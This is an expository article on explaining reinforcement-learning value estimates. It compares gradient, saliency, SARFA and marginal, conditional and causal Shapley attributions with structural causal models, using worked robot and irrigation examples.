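# Causal and correlational explanations of value estimates in reinforcement learning

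## Value estimates, feature attribution and causal models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number as its reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward in total. Many agents also learn a value estimate, which is a prediction of the total future reward from the current situation or from a particular action in it. The estimate is a single number that comes without reasons, so researchers have developed methods for tracing it back to features of the situation, such as a robot's speed or a patch of a game screen. Some of these methods use association (which features tend to accompany a high estimate) or sensitivity (how much the estimate changes when an input is changed slightly). Others use a causal model,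 which describes what causes what. The two kinds of method can give different explanations for the same agent.

### States, returns and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define it by five objects: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A state is a list of features, and a policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of everything still to come:

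$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The state value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following policy $\pi$ from state $s$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage, $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

Values at successive moments constrain each other, because the return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return after that. For the best possible policy this gives the Bellman equation, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes for action values as

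$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a delivery robot is at its depot with 2 units of charge in a battery that holds 5. If it goes out, it delivers on average two parcels per unit of charge, earns one point per parcel, and the episode ends. If it recharges, it loses one point and starts the next step with a full battery. With $\gamma = 0.9$, we can work backwards from the full battery, where going out is worth 10 and recharging again is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, so the best value is 10. With 2 units, going out at once is worth 4, while recharging first is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$. The best policy therefore recharges, and going out has an advantage of −4 relative to that policy. Advantages depend on the policy, so they change if the robot instead tosses a fair coin at low charge and always goes out at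 full charge. The two action values at low charge are still 4 and 8, but the state value drops to 6 and the advantages become −2 for going out and +2 for recharging.

### Learning the estimate, and getting it wrong

The robot does not know these numbers at the start. Q-learning, the classic method, nudges the current estimate towards a target made from the reward that arrived and the best estimate at the next state:

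$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big).$$

Suppose all estimates start at zero, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the robot recharges and then goes out. The estimate for recharging falls to −0.5, since the update includes only the immediate reward of −1, and the estimate for going out on a full battery rises to 5. On a second pass the target for recharging is $-1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 3.5$, and its estimate rises to 1.5, because the reward from the parcels affects the estimates for earlier actions one step at a time.

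A video game has too many states for a table of values, so a neural network estimates the values instead. The deep Q-network (DQN) stores recent experience in a buffer, draws random batches from it, and adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target. An older, frozen copy of the network supplies the target's estimate of future reward. This is ordinary regression, except that the network trains partly on its own estimates.

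Those guesses tend to be too high. Suppose two actions in the next state are both truly worth 10 and the network estimates them at 9 and 11. The errors cancel on average, but taking the maximum selects the 11, which makes the target for the previous state too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reported substantial overestimation by DQN in some Atari games and proposed Double DQN, in which one copy of the network selects the next action and another evaluates it. This only partly fixed the problem. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared Double DQN's predictions with the returns it then achieved in 57 Atari games, and found overestimation in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Their own method, which trains two value functions against each other, reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games but did not eliminate it. A variant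 with two fully separate networks often underestimated instead.

The return that a state actually leads to can differ from the network's estimate of it, so a good explanation of the estimate may be a poor guide to the return. How the estimate affects behaviour also depends on the agent. A Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. In actor-critic methods, as Murphy describes them, a separate policy (the actor) chooses the action, and the value function (the critic) helps to steady the actor's training, so explaining the critic is not enough to explain what the agent does.

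### Attribution, and why anybody wants one

An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. Two common kinds are saliency maps, which mark the pixels an output is most sensitive to, and Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be revealed.

Beechey and colleagues cite oversight as their motive for explaining an agent's behaviour. They ask whether a human operator who cannot understand an agent's decisions should let it control a nuclear fusion reactor. Explanations would also help engineers check value estimates, which can be wrong, as the Atari results show. An engineer may want to know which input inflated an estimate, or whether a correct estimate depends on something that will soon stop being true.

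Suppose the robot has a lamp on its casing whose brightness follows its charge, and the network receives both the charge $C$ and the lamp reading $L$. The two matched on practically every round of training, so $2C$, $2L$ and $C + L$ all fit the experience equally well as estimates of the value of going out. If the network learned $C + L$, an attribution that splits the credit evenly between charge and lamp is correct about the network. However, the lamp has no effect on whether the robot delivers parcels, and the attribution scores alone do not show this.

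### Structural causal models

To state what the lamp does and does not do, one needs a notation for causes. The standard one is the structural causal model. In the definition that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use, it has four parts: background variables that the model leaves unexplained, the variables of interest, one equation for each variable of interest giving its value from its direct causes and its background noise, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the robot going out on a round, with $Y$ the number of parcels, the equations might be

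$$C \leftarrow U_C, \qquad L \leftarrow C + U_L, \qquad Y \leftarrow 2C + U_Y.$$

Here $U_C$ is whatever left the battery at its present level, $U_L$ is a lamp fault (nearly always zero), and $U_Y$ is the effect of traffic, which averages zero. The arrow in the equations means that the charge sets the lamp, and not the other way round.

A causal graph is the same model without the arithmetic. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here $C \to L$ and $C \to Y$. Most of its content is in the missing arrows. Omitting the arrow from $L$ to $Y$ is an assumption that the lamp has no direct effect on deliveries, whereas including an arrow only allows for a direct effect, of any size and either sign.

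The do-operator represents an intervention. Writing $do(L = 5)$ means replacing the lamp's own equation with $L \leftarrow 5$ and leaving the other equations unchanged. Normally, when the lamp shows 5, the battery is full and the robot delivers about ten parcels. If somebody fits a brighter bulb to a robot with 2 units of charge, the lamp shows 5 but the robot delivers about four parcels.

Charge is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither affects the other. Confounders can also make the worse of two treatments look better. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. Age is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4, and patients on treatment 1 recover only if it is below $0.4 - \Delta$. If $\Delta$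 is 0.2, the clinic's records show that nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because they are all too old, while a quarter of those on treatment 1 do. But if everyone received treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 20% if everyone received treatment 1.

Sometimes one can repair this from records alone. If $Z$ is the only common cause of $X$ and $Y$ and the records include it, then Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, gives the recipe: work out how $Y$ depends on $X$ within each group of $Z$, then average over the groups in proportion to their size,

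$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z).$$

The clinic defeats even this, since no younger patient ever received treatment 0 and there is nothing to average.

The same problem exists in a Markov decision process. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, a hidden operating error influences both whether a shop's manager reorders stock and how much the shop earns. On logged days with low stock and no order, the average profit is 0.1. When an agent imposes "no order" at low stock regardless of the error, the expected profit is 0.82. Either figure could serve as the reward in a textbook decision process, and the notation would be the same. The difference matters most for agents that learn from other people's logs.

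### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts such questions into three levels. The first is association, $P(y \mid x)$, which concerns what seeing $X$ suggests about $Y$. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second is intervention, $P(y \mid do(x))$, such as what happens to sales if the shop doubles its price. The third is the counterfactual, $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, such as what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given that he completed only two years and given his current earnings. A model that can answer questions at one level can answer those below it, but not necessarily those above it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* formalizes this limit in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined.

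An action value belongs to both of the first two levels, association and intervention. An agent that picks its own actions during training learns what follows from *doing* them, but it does not set the features of the state in the same way and instead observes them as they are. So $Q(s,a)$, even when accurate, is interventional with respect to the action and associational with respect to the state. It estimates the return to expect if the agent does $a$, among cases where the state happens to look like $s$. Asking which features produced the estimate is therefore asking about the part that the agent never tested by intervention during training.

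*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) sets out a fixed three-step procedure for the third level. Suppose the robot went out this morning with 2 units of charge, its lamp read 2, and it delivered three parcels. How many would it have delivered with a full battery?

1. Recover the noise (abduction). The model predicts four parcels from 2 units, so three parcels mean $U_Y = -1$: traffic cost the robot one delivery. The lamp matched the charge, so $U_L = 0$.
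2. Set the variable (action). Replace the equation for charge with $C \leftarrow 5$.
3. Recompute (prediction). With the same traffic, $Y = 2 \times 5 - 1 = 9$, and the lamp reads 5.

The interventional answer is ten because it averages over traffic on a new day, while the counterfactual answer is nine because it concerns this morning, when traffic was slow. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that the procedure becomes an ordinary intervention without its first step and plain association without its second.

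The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that estimates like this one depend on how the noise enters the model. The estimate of nine parcels assumes that the effect of traffic is added to deliveries. If traffic multiplies deliveries instead, delivering three parcels when the model predicted four implies a factor of 0.75, and a full battery would have led to 7.5 parcels. Both models predict an average of ten parcels from a full battery, so an experiment that measured only the average could not distinguish them.

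*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) applies this distinction to models that generate video of what a car will meet on the road. To predict what would have happened if the car had braked and the other vehicles had moved as they did, a model must recover that particular traffic from the recorded outcome. A model that receives only the earlier history and the new action does not have that outcome.

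### The network and the world as separate things to explain

Two systems have now appeared, and both have causes in them. In the trained network, inputs cause an output. Its equations are available in full, and anyone with access can overwrite an input and watch the estimate change. In the environment, charge causes deliveries. There the equations are usually unknown, and changing a variable means touching the world or trusting a model of it. For the robot whose estimate for going out is $C + L$, these are the effects of a one-unit change:

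| What happens | Estimate for going out | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody observes a lamp one unit brighter, on ordinary rounds | +2 | +2 |
| Somebody overwrites the network's lamp input | +1 | 0 |
| Somebody overwrites the network's charge input | +1 | 0 |
| Somebody makes the real lamp brighter | +1 | 0 |
| Somebody adds charge to the real battery | +2 | +2 |

Overwriting the charge input changes the value estimate half as much as charging the battery does, because charging the battery also brightens the lamp, and the lamp's brightness is another input to the network. Both figures are correct. The first measures how the estimate responds to the charge input with the other inputs held fixed, and the second measures how it responds to a change in the battery itself. Observing a brighter lamp gives the same figures as charging the battery, but they are not the lamp's effect, because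 fitting a brighter bulb would not charge the battery.

Beechey and colleagues similarly distinguish between explaining an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions. Their example is a vehicle that follows road signs showing an arrow and a distance. The arrow at the first junction determines which way the vehicle turns but doesn't affect the journey's length, because both routes are equally long. The printed distance doesn't affect the route but helps predict the return. Their "outcomes" differ slightly from the environment side of the table above, because they measure how the return changes when the agent cannot observe a feature and acts on less information, whereas an intervention on the environment changes the feature itself.

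The road signs also show that a feature can affect the value estimate without affecting the decision. Suppose the depot gives the robot three extra points on Fridays, whatever it does next. At 2 units of charge, the value of going out rises from 4 to 7 and the value of recharging from 8 to 11, so the estimate changes but the robot still recharges. Charge can change the decision, because going out has the higher value above 4 units. Anyone explaining a value estimate therefore has to identify which features change the estimate and which change the choice. It is still unclear how much a causal model adds to the answer, and whether it can predict what will happen to the estimate, the choice and the parcels when somebody changes the battery itself and not just the number that the network reads.

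## How saliency and Shapley methods attribute a value estimate

Most standard attribution methods change a value network's inputs and record how the estimate changes. They differ in how much they change each input and what they replace it with, and most of the disagreement is about the replacement.

### Gradients

A gradient method uses an infinitesimal change in each input. Feature $i$ gets the score $\partial V/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the value estimate changes per unit of $x_i$ at the present state. The scores take very little compute because one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, gives them for all inputs.

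A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood, though. Take the delivery robot under its best policy. With less than 4 units of charge it recharges first, so the state is worth 8 whatever the exact charge, and the slope at 2 units is zero. A full battery is nevertheless worth 10. Integrated gradients is a repair that adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, write it as

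$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

These scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. If the baseline is 2 units, a full battery scores 2, which is the correct difference, but the score depends on a baseline that someone had to choose.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) raise a different objection for agents that see a screen. A gradient can point in a direction with no physical meaning, and changing the pixels in that direction tends to produce an image the game could never display. They found others' gradient-based saliency maps hard to interpret.

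### Blurring part of the screen

Their alternative is to blur a small patch and measure what happens. Let $I$ be the current frame, $A$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a soft-edged mask centred on pixel $(i,j)$. With $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the altered frame and the score for the value estimate are

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M, \qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2.$$

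Blurring the ball in Pong only makes its position less certain. Covering it with a grey square would be simpler but would also add information, because the square has its own edges and colour. The method repeats the blurring at about every fifth pixel and scales the resulting scores up into a map. Applying the same formula to the policy's outputs gives a second map, for the actor.

The 2017 experiments used actor-critic agents on Atari games, and some of the maps contradicted what the researchers had thought from watching the agents play. The Pong agent won over 95% of the time, often with a shot that its opponent could not return. To someone watching, it seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen before taking this shot. The maps showed that the agent's outputs depended almost entirely on its own paddle, and not on the ball, as the ball approached, and then only on the ball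 after the shot. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves against a predictable opponent. In Breakout, the critic's map was almost blank until, within 20 frames, it lit up at the far left of the brick wall, where the agent then dug a tunnel.

The measurement does not fully support the interpretation of the Pong maps. These agents have a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame. A network that received the ball's position in earlier frames may lose little when the ball is blurred in one frame. In that case, a low score means that the current frame added little, but the ball's path may still matter a great deal. Squaring the difference also discards its sign, so the map does not show whether a patch raised or lowered the estimate.

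### Scores for one action

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that each output of a Q-network encodes both the value of the current state and the value of the action in it. A feature that makes the whole situation better or worse will therefore appear in the saliency map for every action.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates this with a chess position. The engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it traps the black rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so a method that measures the change in $V$, or in the Q-value of the chosen move, marks the queen as important. A black pawn on c6 causes a different error. Removing it improves another bishop move without changing the value of the chosen move. This shifts the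 policy as a whole, so a method that measures change in the policy marks the pawn as important.

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), corrects for both. It turns the Q-values into proportions with a softmax and measures how far the chosen action $\hat a$ falls when the state $s$ becomes the perturbed state $s'$:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a).$$

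Then it compares the proportions among the remaining actions before and after, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ (a measure of how much two distributions differ), and sets $K = 1/(1+D)$. $K$ is close to 1 if these proportions barely change. The score is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, $2K\Delta p/(K + \Delta p)$, which is low if either is low.

When the robot has 2 units of charge, going out is worth 4 and recharging 8, so recharging has a softmax share of 0.98. The Friday bonus adds 3 to both values, but a softmax depends only on differences, so the share stays at 0.98 and the day of the week scores zero. Changing the charge to 5 units makes going out worth 10, which lowers the share of recharging to 0.12 and gives charge a score of 0.93. (With only two actions, $K$ is always 1.) However, the scores depend on the units of reward. If all rewards were divided by ten, the robot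 would make the same choices, but the score for charge would fall to 0.26.

Puri and colleagues gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty players with ratings between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with SARFA's maps, 41% with maps from the blurring method's formulas, and 25% with maps of the plain change in Q-value. The paper's text describes the last of these as marginally better than no map, but its figures contradict this. The puzzle results show that maps can mislead people badly, and that SARFA's misled them less. In a second test, SARFA's scores agreed better than the older methods' with the pieces that three stronger players had marked as important. Neither test shows that the maps are faithful to the engine's evaluation, since a strong player could draw a helpful map without knowing anything about the engine.

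### Shapley values

Blurring and SARFA disturb one feature or patch at a time, so they miss the importance of features that are redundant with each other. Suppose a robot's network computes the value of going out as twice the larger of its charge and lamp readings. When both readings are 5, the estimate is 10. Setting either one to zero leaves the estimate at 10, so each would get a score of zero, even though setting both to zero reduces the estimate to zero.

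Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, deal with redundancy by measuring what a feature adds to every possible subset of the others. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties have a majority, but none has one alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, each party turns a losing coalition into a winning one in a third of the possible orders. Each therefore gets a third of the credit, including the party with two seats.

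To explain an estimate, treat the features as the players and let $v(S)$ be the estimate when only the features in the set $S$ are available. With $n$ features in the full set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. In the robot's case, if a missing reading counts as zero, whichever of charge and lamp comes first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5.

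Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The scores sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the gap between the estimate with all features available and the estimate with none.
- **Linearity.** The scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add equally to every subset get equal scores.
- **Nullity.** A feature that never adds anything gets zero.

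Linearity helps explain why an agent preferred one action to another. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference between two actions' Q-values. By linearity, the result is the attribution for one action minus the attribution for the other.

The axioms constrain the scores once there is a $v$, but they do not say what $v$ should be, and the network does not supply one, because it needs a number in every input. Somebody has to decide what fills the gaps. There are two common answers, both of which average over possible values of the missing features $\bar S$:

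$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The conditional version draws the missing values from cases that match the available values, while the marginal version draws them from all cases. A third version uses one fixed reference value per feature, such as the zeros above. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the conditional and marginal versions agree only when the features are independent.

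Beechey and colleagues define "all cases" for an agent as the states it visits when it follows its policy, weighted by how often it visits them. The attribution therefore depends on these visits as well as on the network. Two robots with identical value networks can get different explanations for the same state if one of them rarely lets its battery run down. Because the scores measure departures from an average, each feature's conditional contribution to the value estimate averages exactly zero over those same visits, so ranking features by their mean score is impossible.

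### Reducing the cost

The formula uses $v$ for every subset of the $n$ features, and each $v$ is an average over states, so the computation for one exact explanation grows as $2^n$ times the number of states. With 36 features, there are about 69 billion subsets.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the calculation with two trained networks, a method called FastSVERL. One network learns $v$. Its input is a state with a random set of features replaced by an out-of-range number, and it is trained to predict the value estimate for the complete state. Many states look the same once masked, so it cannot predict every estimate exactly. Its squared error is smallest when it outputs the average estimate over those states, which is the conditional $v(S)$.

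The other network takes a state and outputs all $n$ attributions at once. Its training relies on the fact that Shapley values also solve a least-squares problem. The network adjusts its outputs $\hat\phi_i(s)$ to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,S}\Big[\Big(v_s(S) - v_s(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \hat\phi_i(s)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where the random draw of $S$ favours very small and very large subsets. A final correction spreads any leftover equally over the features, so that the total is right. Once both networks are ready, an explanation takes a single pass.

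Beechey and Şimşek could compute exact values for a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, and the mean squared error against those values fell below 0.01. Errors in the network for $v$ carried over into the attributions. In an artificial grid world, the training needed to reach a fixed accuracy grew with the number of states, but hardly at all with the number of features when the number of states stayed the same. In the largest Mastermind game, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, the two networks converged after roughly 1.9 million updates in total, about as many as with 24 features. Exact values cannot be computed at that size, so this result shows that training converges but not whether the attributions are accurate. Beechey and Şimşek also used the large games to test explanations of action probabilities, for which the method has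 the same form as for value estimates.

A shortcut removes the need for a network for $v$. At each training step, it picks one random state that shares the available features with the state in question, and uses the output for that state in place of $v(S)$. This output is noisy but equals $v(S)$ on average, and least squares averages out the noise. On the small Mastermind game, the shortcut halved the total training and matched the accuracy of training on exact values of $v$. Beechey and Şimşek also explained a deep Q-network's value estimates during its training. With one or two explanation updates for each update of the agent, the attributions became very inaccurate when the policy improved suddenly. Ten or more kept the error fairly low.

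### Rain, soil and a display

FastSVERL computes conditional values quickly, but that helps only if conditional values are what somebody wants. A small example shows how much depends on the choice. An agent waters a field. Let $W$ be the rainfall and $X$ the soil moisture, both measured as departures from their averages, and let $U$ be everything else that wets or dries the soil. $W$ and $U$ are independent with mean zero. A display $D$ shows the soil moisture. The equations are

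$$X \leftarrow W + U, \qquad D \leftarrow X,$$

and the network receives $W$, $X$ and $D$ and computes the value of leaving the tap closed as $Q = 2X$. Today $W = 1$, $X = 2$ and $D = 2$, so $Q = 4$. On average $Q$ is zero.

The gradient with respect to $(W, X, D)$ is $(0, 2, 0)$. For the Shapley values, one needs $v$ for each of the eight subsets:

| Available features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
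|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $W$ | 0 | 2 |
| $X$ | 4 | 4 |
| $D$ | 0 | 4 |
| $W, X$ | 4 | 4 |
| $W, D$ | 0 | 4 |
| $X, D$ | 4 | 4 |
| all three | 4 | 4 |

The marginal column is 4 when $X$ is available and 0 otherwise, because the method draws a missing $X$ independently of the rain and the display, and these draws average zero. Soil moisture therefore adds 4 in every order and the other features add nothing, so the attributions are $(0, 4, 0)$.

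In the conditional column, rain alone is worth 2, because soil moisture averages 1 on days with $W = 1$. The display alone is worth 4, because it reveals the soil moisture exactly. Rain, soil moisture and the display can be added in six orders. Rain comes first in two of them and adds 2 each time. In the other four it follows soil moisture or the display and adds nothing, so its score is $4/6 = 2/3$. Soil moisture adds 4 in the two orders where it comes first, 2 in the order rain, soil, display, and nothing in the remaining three, so its score is $10/6 = 5/3$. The same calculation gives the display $5/3$. The conditional values are therefore $(2/3, 5/3, 5/3)$, which sum to 4 as they should.

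None of the attributions matches the effects of intervening in the environment, which are $(2, 2, 0)$. One more unit of rain wets the soil by one unit and raises $Q$ by 2. Pouring a unit of water straight onto the soil also raises $Q$ by 2. Changing the display does not affect $Q$, since the network does not use that input. Gradients and marginal values miss the rain's effect because it passes entirely through the soil. Conditional values credit the rain, but they also credit the display.

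These methods, all sometimes called correlational, work in two different ways. Conditional Shapley values rely on association, so the display gets credit because it is correlated with soil moisture. Gradients, blurring and marginal Shapley values rely on changing an input and measuring how the network's output responds, which is a causal experiment on the network. They leave out causation among the features, so changing the rain input does not change the soil input. Sarpong and Commey describe all gradient-based methods as computing "associational quantities", meaning that the scores are not effects of changing a feature in the outside world. That description is fair in this sense, but the gradient $(0, 2, 0)$ would be the same if rain and soil moisture had never been correlated.

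### The dispute between marginal and conditional values

The dispute over conditional and marginal expectations began with SHAP, a software package by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee. SHAP defined its scores with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this was a mistake because the marginal expectations were already the right choice.

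Their argument relies on the distinction between a feature of the world and the number in the network's input. When an experimenter overwrites some inputs, the others keep the joint distribution they had before, so the expected output after setting the inputs in $S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

which is the marginal $v$. The calculation needs no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer. Some authors accordingly call marginal values "interventional", a confusing name for scores that give the rain nothing.

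Janzing and colleagues support this with an example much like the display. In it, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, conditional Shapley values split the credit of one half equally between them, although the function never uses $x_2$. The nullity axiom does not prevent this, because it applies to $v$ rather than $f$, and the conditional $v$ depends on whether $x_2$ is available.

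They also ran simulations with linear models, on artificial data and on smartphone sensor readings, and found that marginal values came closer to the true contributions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. The simulations show how accurately the software estimates each quantity, but they could not have favoured conditional values.

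The main argument against marginal values is that they require impossible inputs. To find $v$ when only the soil reading is available, the marginal method combines today's soil reading with a display reading from some other day, although the display always matches the soil. Beechey and colleagues, who credit Frye and colleagues with this observation, argue that the change in a policy's output has no meaningful interpretation when the policy receives a state that cannot exist. They mainly use conditional values in their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), which explains behaviour and outcomes as well as value estimates. They add that giving unused features zero attribution matters less than it seems, because trained networks use nearly every input to some degree.

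In the rain example, suppose training had produced $Q = 12X - 10D$. This equals $2X$ on every day that the display works, so no amount of ordinary experience could distinguish the two networks. The marginal values are now $(0, 24, -20)$. They still sum to 4, but they make two inputs that have never differed appear to push the estimate strongly in opposite directions. The conditional values are still $(2/3, 5/3, 5/3)$.

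Whether the marginal or conditional values explain the estimate better depends on whether the display can fail. If it sticks at zero while the soil is at 2, the estimate jumps from 4 to 24. Only the marginal values reveal this risk. The argument from impossible states is therefore strong for combinations that can never arise, such as a chessboard with no kings, but weaker for those that merely never arose in training, which matter to an engineer worried about a broken sensor.

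Conditional values are justified by a proof from Beechey and colleagues that the conditional $v(S)$ is the best guess at the full value estimate, in mean squared error, for somebody who can see only the features in $S$. A conditional score therefore measures how much a feature helps an observer predict the estimate, and by that measure the display deserves as much credit as the soil.

### Causal Shapley values

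Neither side of that dispute gives the rain credit for wetting the soil. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, do so by changing $v$ again:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big].$$

The formula looks like the one in Janzing and colleagues' argument, but here the intervention happens in the world, and its effects reach the other features before the network receives them. In the rain example, only two entries differ from the conditional column. Setting the display to 2 does not wet the soil, so the display alone has a value of 0 instead of 4, and the rain and display together have a value of 2. Rain now adds 2 in the three orders where it precedes soil moisture and 0 in the other three, so it scores 1. Soil moisture adds 2 when it follows rain and 4 when it precedes it, so it scores 3. The display scores 0, and the result is $(1,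 3, 0)$.

Heskes and colleagues split each score into a direct part, from putting the feature's own value into the network, and an indirect part, from the resulting shift in the features it influences. The rain's score of 1 is entirely indirect, and the soil's score of 3 is entirely direct. Marginal Shapley values have no indirect part by definition, so they give no credit to root causes that act only through other features.

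Heskes and colleagues compared marginal and causal Shapley values on a model of daily bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., with the date, season and weather as features. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, both days at about 13 degrees Celsius. With marginal values, the explanations for the two days were almost the same and mostly credited temperature. But 13 degrees was low for October and high for December. Causal values also gave credit to the season, so the two explanations differed. One reason to prefer causal values is psychological, since people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what is normal for the circumstances. Heskes and colleagues did not test this on users, but they recommend that it be tested.

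A causal Shapley value is an average over orders, so it may not equal the effect of any single intervention. The rain's score of 1 is midway between 2, its effect when the soil moisture can change in response, and 0, its effect when something else has already fixed the soil moisture. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat proposed in 2019, avoid mixing these two effects by using only the orders in which causes precede their effects. In the rain example the only such order is rain, soil, display, and the scores are $(2, 2, 0)$. These scores match the effects of the unit interventions by coincidence, and would have been $(2, 6, 0)$ if the soil moisture had been 4 today.

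Asymmetric Shapley values can also change in response to causal arrows that have no strength. Heskes and colleagues show this with a network that outputs 1 when two fair coins differ. Each coin gets a score of 1/4. Adding a zero-strength arrow from the first coin to the second changes the scores to 0 and 1/2.

We can check all these methods by replacing the agent's network with one that computes $2D$ from the display alone. The new network gives the same estimates as the original on every ordinary day. The scores below are for $(W, X, D)$.

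| Method | Network computes $2X$ | Network computes $2D$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | How fast does the estimate change when one input number changes slightly? |
| Marginal Shapley | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 4) | How much does each input number contribute, if the missing inputs ignore it? |
| Conditional Shapley | (2/3, 5/3, 5/3) | (2/3, 5/3, 5/3) | How much does each feature tell an observer about the estimate? |
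| Causal Shapley | (1, 3, 0) | (2/3, 5/3, 5/3) | How much does setting each feature in the world move the expected estimate, averaged over orders? |
| Unit change in the environment | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 2) | What happens to the estimate if somebody changes this one thing? |

Conditional values cannot distinguish the two networks, so they are a poor way to find out which sensor an agent depends on. Asymmetric values have the same problem. They are $(2, 2, 0)$ for both networks, so the display gets no credit even when it is the only input the network uses. Gradients and marginal values identify the sensor, but they would lead a reader to think that rain is irrelevant to the estimate.

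The last two rows of the table require the knowledge that rain wets the soil and that the display does not, which neither the network nor a log of its inputs contains. Heskes and colleagues require only a partial causal order of the features and, for features at the same level, a judgement on whether they influence each other or share a hidden cause. They estimate the rest from data. If the order is wrong, the scores are wrong too, and the calculation does not reveal the error. The debate over whether attributions need this knowledge continues in *cc-Shapley* (2026), which asserts in its subtitle that measuring the importance of several features together "needs causal context".

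## Features that change the value and features that change the decision

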